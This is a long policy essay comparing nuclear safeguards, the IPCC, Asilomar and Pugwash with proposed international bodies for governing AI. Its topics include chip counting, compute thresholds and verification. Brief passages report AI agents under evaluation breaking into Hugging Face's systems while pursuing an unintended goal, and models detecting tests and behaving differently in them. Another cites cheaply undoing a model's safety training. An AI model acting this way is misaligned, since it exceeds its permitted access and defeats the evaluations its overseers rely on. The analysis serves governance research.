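Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 60 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190. It should have 70 left, but inspectors find 62. The missing 8 kilograms is a "significant quantity", which an IAEA glossary defines as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

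The shortfall is significant because a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody can copy either material. If some has left the plant, there are few innocent places it could have gone, so inspectors can raise the alarm without knowing the government's intentions. If a government takes all 8 kilograms at once, inspectors may find a broken seal or a missing can, and if it takes a little each week, it leaves a gap in the yearly balance. It can try to hide the theft by exaggerating waste, substituting dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant on inspection day, but each of these methods creates more evidence for inspectors to find.

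### What the accounts miss

Even plutonium is hard to count exactly once it is dissolved in a factory's pipes. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a small reprocessing plant extracts about 800 kilograms of plutonium a year from 80 tonnes of used fuel, and its accounts typically fail to balance by 0.5 to 1 percent, or 4 to 8 kilograms. A plant ten times larger would have a gap of 40 to 80 kilograms a year, enough to hide a significant quantity, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms, every month or two. Cochran also thinks this threshold is about eight times too high, because skilled designers can build a weapon with much less.

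Safeguards can also be too slow. The IAEA estimates that a prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but the agency aims to detect a diversion within a month. Cochran points out that even a month is too short for diplomacy to work. Safeguards therefore deter governments mainly by making discovery likely, and they offer little protection against one that has decided to act quickly.

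Accounts of nuclear material also cannot reveal a plant that nobody has declared. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret sites in 2002, and inspectors later confirmed the violations. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran was complying. After the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. In November 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025) said that they had not yet entered the bombed ones, and that the status of Iran's enriched uranium urgently needed attention.

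NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, lists Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria as other countries that the board has reported to the Security Council. North Korea went on to build weapons anyway. The IAEA says it applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024 and made over 3,000 visits and other field checks. For an agency working on that scale, the record is still good on the whole, but it depended on what the major powers did with the agency's findings.

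### The same steps with chips

An agreement on AI could start in the same way. Countries would declare their advanced chips, operators would keep a register of serial numbers, and inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips. To judge whether a shortfall matters, inspectors would need a threshold like the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material, and it is possible to calculate one for chips.

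In 2024 several governments were using 10^26 arithmetic operations as a threshold for closer scrutiny of a training run. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40 percent of that, it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time. If a data centre had declared 100,000 chips and inspectors found 71,000, they would have good reason to ask about the missing 29,000, because that many could reach the threshold.

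This count could reveal a large secret project to train a new system, and in one respect it would be easier to keep than the plutonium accounts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the sensitive goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could start the count at the factory. The largest training sites are also hard to hide. Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

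But the figure of 29,000 would fall to about 9,600 if developers found a method that needed a third of the computation, and to about 3,200 if they were also willing to wait 300 days. Better engineering also reduces the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but by much less. Cochran estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon takes 6 kilograms with low skill and 3 with high skill. The IAEA has been able to keep its 8-kilogram figure since the 1970s, but an AI agency would have to revise its figure constantly.

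Small leaks become important as the number falls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which is less than a fifth of the original 29,000 but more than half of the 9,600.

A count of chips would miss copied weights, and running them keeps getting cheaper. Gomes reports that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in two years. He also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But chips limit how many copies of a model anyone can run at once, so the count would still give some information about large-scale use.

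The hardest problem is that accounting for every chip proves very little about how the chips are used. Accounting works better for plutonium, because material in a sealed can does no harm and missing material is itself suspicious. A data centre with every chip in place can still be training a forbidden model, which from the outside looks much like serving customers or forecasting the weather. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at enrichment plants, where the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. They solved much of it in the 1990s by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust for particles of highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to avoid releasing. Nobody has an equally reliable test for what a data centre has computed.

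Several researchers are trying to devise a way to check what AI chips are being used for. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Gomes favours attestation, in which the chip records what it is running in a form its owner can't forge. Both methods would make inspection much more like nuclear safeguards. But most chips already in use lack these features, so inspectors would have to treat them differently for years.

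### Proposals for an AI agency

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would cover projects above a certain level of capability or compute, and it could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict their release. OpenAI's leaders suggested tracking compute and energy use but did not specify how inspections would work. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported a similar agency soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as a guide.

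Belfield's plan is much more detailed. National AI safety institutes would first test models together and then agree on common safeguards. Eventually, an International AI Agency would inspect data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same role as the NPT. Every advanced chip would have an identity number and a record of its owners, and only countries the agency had certified could import them. Access to chips would give governments a reason to join, as access to reactors did in the nuclear case. Belfield says the plan might take years or decades, and that it would be much less compelling if training became far more efficient or if developers could spread it across many small sites.

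A year later, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) sought a way to stop large training runs altogether in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. The paper proposes building limits into the chips, such as a cap on total operations or a licence that the owner must keep renewing. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods would make any fixed cap obsolete, so they want a panel of experts to lower it whenever a model reaches a given standard with less compute. The panel could adjust the cap only for methods it knew about.

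Gomes, by contrast, proposes a version of the IAEA that would monitor hardware and let model weights circulate. He thinks that restricting access to models drives people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised use, and that poorer countries need freely available weights because they can't train their own models. His approach would suit large deployments better than small ones, since people can already run many models on ordinary computers that no agency could plausibly register.

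Others have focused on the politics. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a framework centred on the UN. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba and Tencent. Their involvement is some evidence that Chinese institutions will discuss the subject, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. Although Baruch's own negotiations failed, Guerreschi runs a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead a treaty with China.

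No government has set up an agency of this kind, although Guterres renewed his call for global oversight in November 2026.

### Five agreements compared

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other arrangements for policing technologies that have both peaceful and military uses. It covers each one's purpose, powers, governance and response to violations.

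| Arrangement | How members check one another | A failure or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | International inspectors | Iran's secret programme, exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties (US and Russian nuclear arsenals) | Each side inspects the other and watches by satellite | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | International inspectors, who also oversee destruction of stockpiles | Syria used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors |
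| Wassenaar Arrangement (exports of arms and sensitive technology) | Members share information and decide by consensus | Other members accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspection | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |

Wasil and colleagues' main conclusion is that an agreement needs verification. The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system, and its members learned of the Soviet programme from defectors. They also find that members have to balance openness against secrecy. The United States rejected inspections for the convention partly to protect companies' confidential information, and AI companies would raise the same objection. Successful bodies offer something in return for membership, such as help with civilian technology, and give the most advanced countries more influence. On the IAEA's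 board, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear industries.

The comparison supports the case for inspection less strongly than it first appears to. In both Iran and the Soviet Union, people with inside knowledge revealed the secret. Inspectors did not make the first discovery in Iran and could not have made it in the Soviet Union. An AI agreement would probably need similar help from employees of AI companies, who would need a way to report violations to the agency without ruining their lives. The five cases also leave out agreements that were never reached, such as the one Baruch proposed, so they are more useful for learning how to run a treaty than how to get one.

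### Can anyone inspect software?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that inspection works for nuclear weapons because they require special materials that leave measurable traces. They add that AI is mostly software, has uses in every part of society, and can be copied by anyone. They prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves products in stages, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

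The usual reply is that hardware can be monitored even if software can't. As the chip count shows, this works well for the training of very large new systems but poorly for models that already exist. An agency that relied on monitoring hardware would therefore have to act before a model spread.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes even the hardware argument. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Chips won't meet that condition for long, it argues, because smugglers already move them and Chinese companies are learning to make their own. It also objects that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position.

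China's ability to make chips is a serious problem for Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, whose main penalty is to cut off a country's chip supply. It matters less for a treaty that China joined, since China would declare its own factories' output just as the United States would declare its imports. This is one more reason to want China in the agreement.

Nuclear and AI inspection also differ in which countries most need inspecting, though this gets less attention than the problem of software. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers let it see only what they choose. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement would be strictest with the countries that matter least to frontier AI. An effective agency would have to inspect the most valuable projects of the strongest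 states routinely, whereas the IAEA inspects the nuclear powers only by invitation.

The START treaties are a closer precedent because two rivals let each other's inspectors count their most important weapons. These inspections continued for much of three decades, until the war in Ukraine. One proposal described by AI Frontiers follows the same logic and doesn't depend on new kinds of chip. The United States and China would give auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies. Auditors who could read internal records and question staff would learn much that counting chips would miss. They would also see more trade secrets than any nuclear inspector does, and each government would suspect the other's auditors of spying.

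### Hiroshima and mutual vulnerability

People often say that governments accepted nuclear controls because they had seen Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis say that fear of nuclear war was a key motive for founding the IAEA, and they wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also list the sight of ruined cities as a difference between nuclear weapons and AI.

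Röhrlich considers this account too simple, and the dates support her. Hiroshima made the Baruch Plan thinkable within a year, but the two governments still did not agree. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the bombing, and the NPT took effect 25 years after it. Some of the people who built the early institutions didn't believe the weapons could be stopped from spreading. The bombing evidently put nuclear control on the agenda, but something else had to produce the agreements.

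Mutual vulnerability may better explain the later agreements. In 1946 the United States had the only bombs and expected to keep its lead. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even if the other struck first, so additional weapons added little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a plateau in strategic value. The first treaty to limit the two countries' long-range missiles followed in 1972. The NPT had a somewhat different basis, since it let the superpowers keep all their weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting any.

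AI has no obvious plateau. A country can use a better system to build an even better one, and neither the United States nor China has reason to think its systems are good enough. With "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", Hendrycks and colleagues try to find an equivalent to nuclear deterrence in the threat of sabotage. Sabotage is much less certain than nuclear retaliation, because a government would have to discover a dangerous project in time and then disable it without starting a war.

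The common interest behind the NPT has a more plausible counterpart in AI. Neither government would want terrorists or criminals to have a model that could help them make a biological weapon, and the two could agree on that while continuing to compete. However, such an agreement would mostly concern stolen and freely available weights, where chip inspection is weakest.

AI also creates a vulnerability that has no close nuclear parallel. If developers lose control of a very capable system, it could harm the country that built it as much as any other, so even the leader in a race would have a selfish reason to accept limits. But this danger is still a forecast, whereas by 1946 Truman and Stalin already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what the bomb could do. Both governments would have to act on an expert judgement that no past disaster had confirmed, and each would have to trust that the other's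 experts had reached it honestly.

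## Scientific panels and scientists' meetings: the IPCC, Asilomar and Pugwash

Governments that distrust one another have used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two international agencies set up in 1988, to agree on what is known about climate change. They have agreed much less often on what to do about it. The IPCC reviews published research and reports how much of it is settled, but does no research or inspections itself. Afina and Lewis preferred the IPCC to the IAEA as a model for AI. The International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations now follow that model in part.

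Scientists have also acted without waiting for governments. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed on rules for their own experiments. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences kept American and Soviet scientists talking through the Cold War. People cite both when they argue that AI researchers should restrain themselves or talk to their Chinese colleagues.

### How governments approve a sentence

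The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change took about four years. Governments agreed on an outline in September 2017, then they and observer organisations nominated authors. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, made the selection. It chose 721 of the 2,858 nominees for all the main reports of that assessment cycle, trying to balance expertise, region and sex. The IPCC does not pay its authors.

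The IPCC's 2021 report cites more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts reviewed the first draft, and experts and governments reviewed the second. The 234 authors had to answer all of the roughly 78,000 comments, and separate review editors checked that the answers were adequate.

The authors condensed their chapters into a summary of a few dozen pages, which government delegates then reviewed line by line for nearly two weeks. This stage makes the IPCC unusual. The delegates work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. The authors also attend and can refuse wording that the chapters don't support. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

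A minister can't easily dispute a finding in climate negotiations when her own delegation approved it. But delegates sometimes remove material. In 2014 they cut figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on reducing emissions, because some governments feared that others would use the groupings against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

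A full cycle of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that getting governments to approve them has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

### A report with one person in charge

Governments at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give him powers no IPCC chair has. He chooses the writers, sets the scope and has the final say on wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix, but they can't block any of the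 text. The writers may also cite work that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too quickly to wait for review.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second and latest full edition, came out on 3 February 2026. It lists 32 countries and international organisations that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. More than 100 experts contributed, and reviewers from industry included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work, the edition covers only risks that arise from the most capable systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included.

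### The UN's forty experts

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity, so the panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese scientists and a Russian. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other members are senior advisers to his Safety Report. The two bodies therefore check each other less than their separate mandates suggest.

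The panel first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report within three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its contents as a "broad consensus" that does not commit any member to every point. The panel was to consult a wider group of outside experts later. The General Assembly barred it from discussing military AI, a large omission for anyone hoping that the panel could support an arms agreement as the IPCC supported the climate treaties.

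The panel can also issue short briefs between annual reports. Its first, in September 2026, dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's finding that three conditions researchers had warned about had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. It published an advance, unedited version of the brief in time for a meeting of world leaders, and the IPCC could not have produced anything similar in a few months.

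By the end of 2026 the panel had produced a preliminary report and a brief, and several arguments about its independence were unresolved. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel had not explained how it chose its priorities or handled disagreements among members. It was supposed to record disagreements but had mostly smoothed them over. It named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation) without giving the amounts or conditions, and it had published no declarations of members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had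 close links to donors who had financed companies it assesses.

Tucker and colleagues say they have found no evidence of capture, and ask for itemised disclosure and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The IPCC is a model only for the committee, because it keeps its authors' declarations of interests confidential. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database.

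| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors? | An elected bureau, from nominations by governments and observers | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
| Who has the last word? | Governments and authors together, on the summary | The chair | The panel |
| Time between full reports | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, starting in 2027 |
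| Faster publications | Special reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |

### Twenty doublings

How often such a body should report depends on how quickly its subject changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluator METR, find that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and count a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

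If the length of tasks that models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 20 times in a six-year assessment cycle, growing by a factor of about a million. If models could do one-hour tasks when governments agreed on the report's outline, they could do million-hour tasks, about 500 years of full-time work, by the time governments approved its summary. The trend can't be trusted that far, but the calculation shows that the report would describe systems that had long since disappeared.

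A yearly report would span a little over three doublings, which is still tenfold growth. Even the last stage of the IPCC's process would be slow for AI. The 2021 climate report considered papers that journals had accepted by the end of January, and governments approved it in early August. Six months is 1.7 doublings, so the tasks would have become about three times as long in that time.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. That would mean 18 to 22 doublings in six years. The task lengths were much less certain.

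A better objection is that METR measures the wrong thing. Most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that need judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times Google's figure. OpenAI's figure was also growing more slowly.

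If progress on real work were only half as fast as METR's trend, a six-year cycle would still span ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand. Growth between yearly reports would be roughly threefold, which a careful author could allow for. The case against the IPCC's timetable would therefore remain strong, but the case against annual reports would be weaker.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that a year between editions of the Safety Report was still too long, so the report began publishing shorter Key Updates in October 2025. Between January and August of that year, while the first edition was current, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. One of the UN panel's figures also dated quickly. In July 2026 the panel cited a doubling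 time of four to seven months for certain software tasks, and by November METR's estimate was under four months.

### What a fast report gives up

A panel that writes in three months can't answer 78,000 comments, and mistakes get through even the IPCC's slower process. Its 2007 report stated, with no scientific basis, that Himalayan glaciers could be gone by 2035, and nobody corrected this until 2010. Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports will. Less scrutiny may be tolerable for an account of one incident, where the facts are few and readers want them soon, but it is riskier for a claim about whether a whole method of training AI is safe.

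The other loss is that no government has approved the Safety Report or the UN panel's findings in the way that governments approve an IPCC summary, so any government can dismiss a finding as other people's opinion. Among the governments that set up the UN panel, developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide it, and richer countries fiercely opposed this.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a compromise in which an advisory council could change the wording of the annual report if two thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would try to approve the final text by consensus but could approve it by the same majority, with dissent recorded in footnotes, so no single country would have a veto. But a country that lost the vote would not be bound in any useful sense, and the United States, where most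 frontier AI companies are based, was on the losing side in February 2026. The consent of 117 other governments would matter less for AI than for climate change, because emissions are spread across more countries than frontier AI companies are.

The IPCC has partly solved the problem of pace in its work on measuring emissions. It publishes methods for estimating a country's greenhouse gas emissions, governments approve them once, and countries then use them to produce new figures without renegotiating the methods. An AI panel could try the same approach. Governments would slowly negotiate how to measure a model's ability to hack or to do research unsupervised, and technical staff would update the results every month or two. The methods would need revising more often than those for emissions, because models now detect some tests and behave differently in them, but agreeing on a new test every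 year would still be much easier than agreeing on every result.

A panel on frontier AI also needs access to evidence that others currently control, and this condition is harder to meet. The IPCC works from published research and measurements that other scientists can check. Much of the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it, and they keep some of it private, as MPs learned when Anthropic refused to give them METR's full report. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticises companies for assessing their own systems but relies on a good deal of evidence from those companies.

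### Szilard and the French neutrons

A scientific report, however good, leaves the decision to somebody else. The physicist Leo Szilard tried instead to change what scientists themselves did. In early 1939, just after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, he and others at Columbia University found that the splitting released extra neutrons, which could split more atoms and sustain a reaction. Szilard saw that this might lead to a bomb, and that German physicists read the same journals as his colleagues. He asked those colleagues, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, to keep such results secret.

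Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it. Joliot-Curie refused, and in April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released. The Americans then published too. Within days of the French paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a new explosive.

Szilard had more success the next year, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurement of how well graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists later made their own measurement and got a discouraging result, probably because their graphite was impure, so they relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. In 1940 American physicists also set up a committee to hold back sensitive papers.

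Katja Grace studied the episode in 2015 for lessons that might apply to AI risk. In Hatz's summary, she found that Szilard had "at best limited or ambiguous success", though his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists think harder about the uses of their work. Her assessment seems fair. The first attempt failed because it needed everyone's cooperation and one laboratory refused. The second worked better because the war had changed what physicists were willing to do, though secrecy inside the bomb project later had its own failures. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also cites, add that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation requires, which is a serious problem if the same scientists later hope to reach an agreement with a rival.

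### A pause and four levels of risk

Biologists had more success with a pause in 1974. They had recently learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped the plan after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

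That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into bacteria. They also asked for caution about animal DNA in general, but most of biology could carry on. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

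In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre to decide how recombinant DNA research could restart. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and matched the precautions to the risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice, while high-risk ones needed a laboratory with airlocks, filtered air, and showers for people leaving. The biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for a second kind of barrier, bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Participants agreed that a few experiments should not yet be done at all. A session in which lawyers explained who might be sued after an accident helped them decide.

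In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on the meeting. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and an institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as researchers gained experience and the worst fears looked exaggerated.

### Twenty-three principles

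The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a meeting on AI at the same conference centre in January 2017. The participants produced 23 principles, each of which needed support from at least 90 percent of them. One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled. In 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister about the prospect of such systems. Thousands of people signed the principles, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

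The 1975 and AI meetings at Asilomar had little in common apart from the venue. In 1975 the biologists were deciding on what terms to end a pause that was already in force, and they left with a list of the containment each type of experiment required. The AI principles name no experiments, set no thresholds and assign nobody to check compliance, so a company could sign all 23 without changing anything it does. They have some value as a record of what the heads of today's leading AI companies once said they believed, which critics can quote back at them.

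In March 2023 the institute sought a moratorium like the one that preceded the Asilomar conference, with an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped training. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. Several signatories of the 1974 letter would otherwise have done the experiments themselves, so they achieved much of the pause by agreeing to stop their own work.

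The containment levels have had more influence on AI than the principles. Anthropic grades its precautions by "AI Safety Levels", named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use today, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that it released Claude 4 Opus with Level 3 protections. According to the Safety Report, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve. But each company writes its own levels and decides when a model has reached one, whereas in 1976 the NIH wrote the guidelines and required the universities it funded to follow them.

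### Grants, and questions left out

Asilomar depended on a small, publicly funded academic field. Most of the researchers knew one another, a rival who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing, and a few public funders could make an agreement a condition of employment. Scientists who delayed their work lost some priority but didn't risk bankruptcy. Berg doubted that Asilomar could easily be repeated. He wrote in 2008 that the scientists of the 1970s had worked mostly in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists now worked for companies.

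These conditions barely hold for frontier AI. Its developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and none of them depends on a research grant. A company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors. Even in biology, the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none. Asilomar is a better precedent for AI research at universities, where a funder could, for instance, require precautions for experiments that deliberately make a model deceptive. To impose precautions on companies, a government would need some other means, such as licensing or control of the chips.

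Critics complain instead that the scientists at Asilomar chose what would be debated. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and spent the time on whether bacteria might escape. Few people from outside science had any say. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. Scholars such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have since argued that the meeting led the public to see new biology as a set of technical hazards for experts to manage, and left little room to ask who wanted the technology or who would own it.

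Berg replied that time was short and the participants had to settle whether the experiments could resume. His point has some merit, since they could probably agree in three and a half days only because the question was narrow. But wider participation was less dangerous than many of the scientists feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field, to review them. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additional safeguards.

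The AI bodies have drawn the same criticism. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel emphasized frontier systems and catastrophe, in line with the research interests of its most prominent members, and gave less thorough treatment to the everyday harms of existing AI. The Safety Report is at least explicit about its narrow scope. Catastrophic risks may well deserve the most attention, but a panel has to show how it reached that view if it wants people outside the field to accept it.

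### Pugwash and the sealed boxes

The founders of Pugwash wanted to reach the other side of the Cold War, whereas Asilomar's scientists mostly had to persuade colleagues in friendly countries. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto asking scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 people from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, gathered in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Szilard attended. The organiser, Joseph Rotblat, had left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb.

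Participants in the Pugwash meetings came as individuals and talked in private, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. This was truer of the Americans than of the Soviet scientists, who needed permission to travel and seldom departed from the official position, so some Western officials regarded the meetings as propaganda. But the Soviet participants also reported to people in power, which made them worth talking to. The Americans had access as well. Jerome Wiesner attended a meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

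There is reasonable evidence that ideas reached governments this way. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments were trying to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. At a Pugwash conference that September, scientists from both countries proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that each country would allow on its soil. In December Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy he would accept three of them on Soviet soil. But the two sides still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

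The other main example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash and similar meetings that one side's defences would drive the other to build more missiles. Soviet participants at first found this absurd, since a defensive weapon seemed good, but by the end of the decade their government had accepted the argument. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who used Soviet archives and interviews, gives the scientists much of the credit. They probably did influence the Soviet position, but how much is less clear, because the leadership had other reasons to change its mind. Soviet defences were expensive and worked badly, and the United States had started to build its own.

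### Dialogues with Chinese scientists

The closest counterpart in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened them. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and later ones in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants recalled Cold War scientific contacts and proposed red lines for AI systems, such as not copying or improving themselves without human approval and not helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

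No treaty contains these limits yet. It would be harsh to fault the meetings for this, because they are only a few years old and the treaty on missile defences came 15 years after the first Pugwash conference. By METR's measure, though, AI is probably advancing too fast for governments to take that long over a treaty. The dialogues do have one route into official work, through Russell, Yao and Zhang, who are all senior advisers to the Safety Report. Ideas that survive the private discussion can therefore reach a text that many governments read.

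The scientists at Pugwash understood the weapons as well as anyone, because many had worked on them. Several participants in the AI dialogues are professors who do not have inside access to the most advanced systems or decide when a company trains the next one. They may be able to tell their governments which risks to worry about, but not what a rival laboratory is doing. People from the companies would know more, but they would have trade secrets to protect and, if American, export rules to obey.

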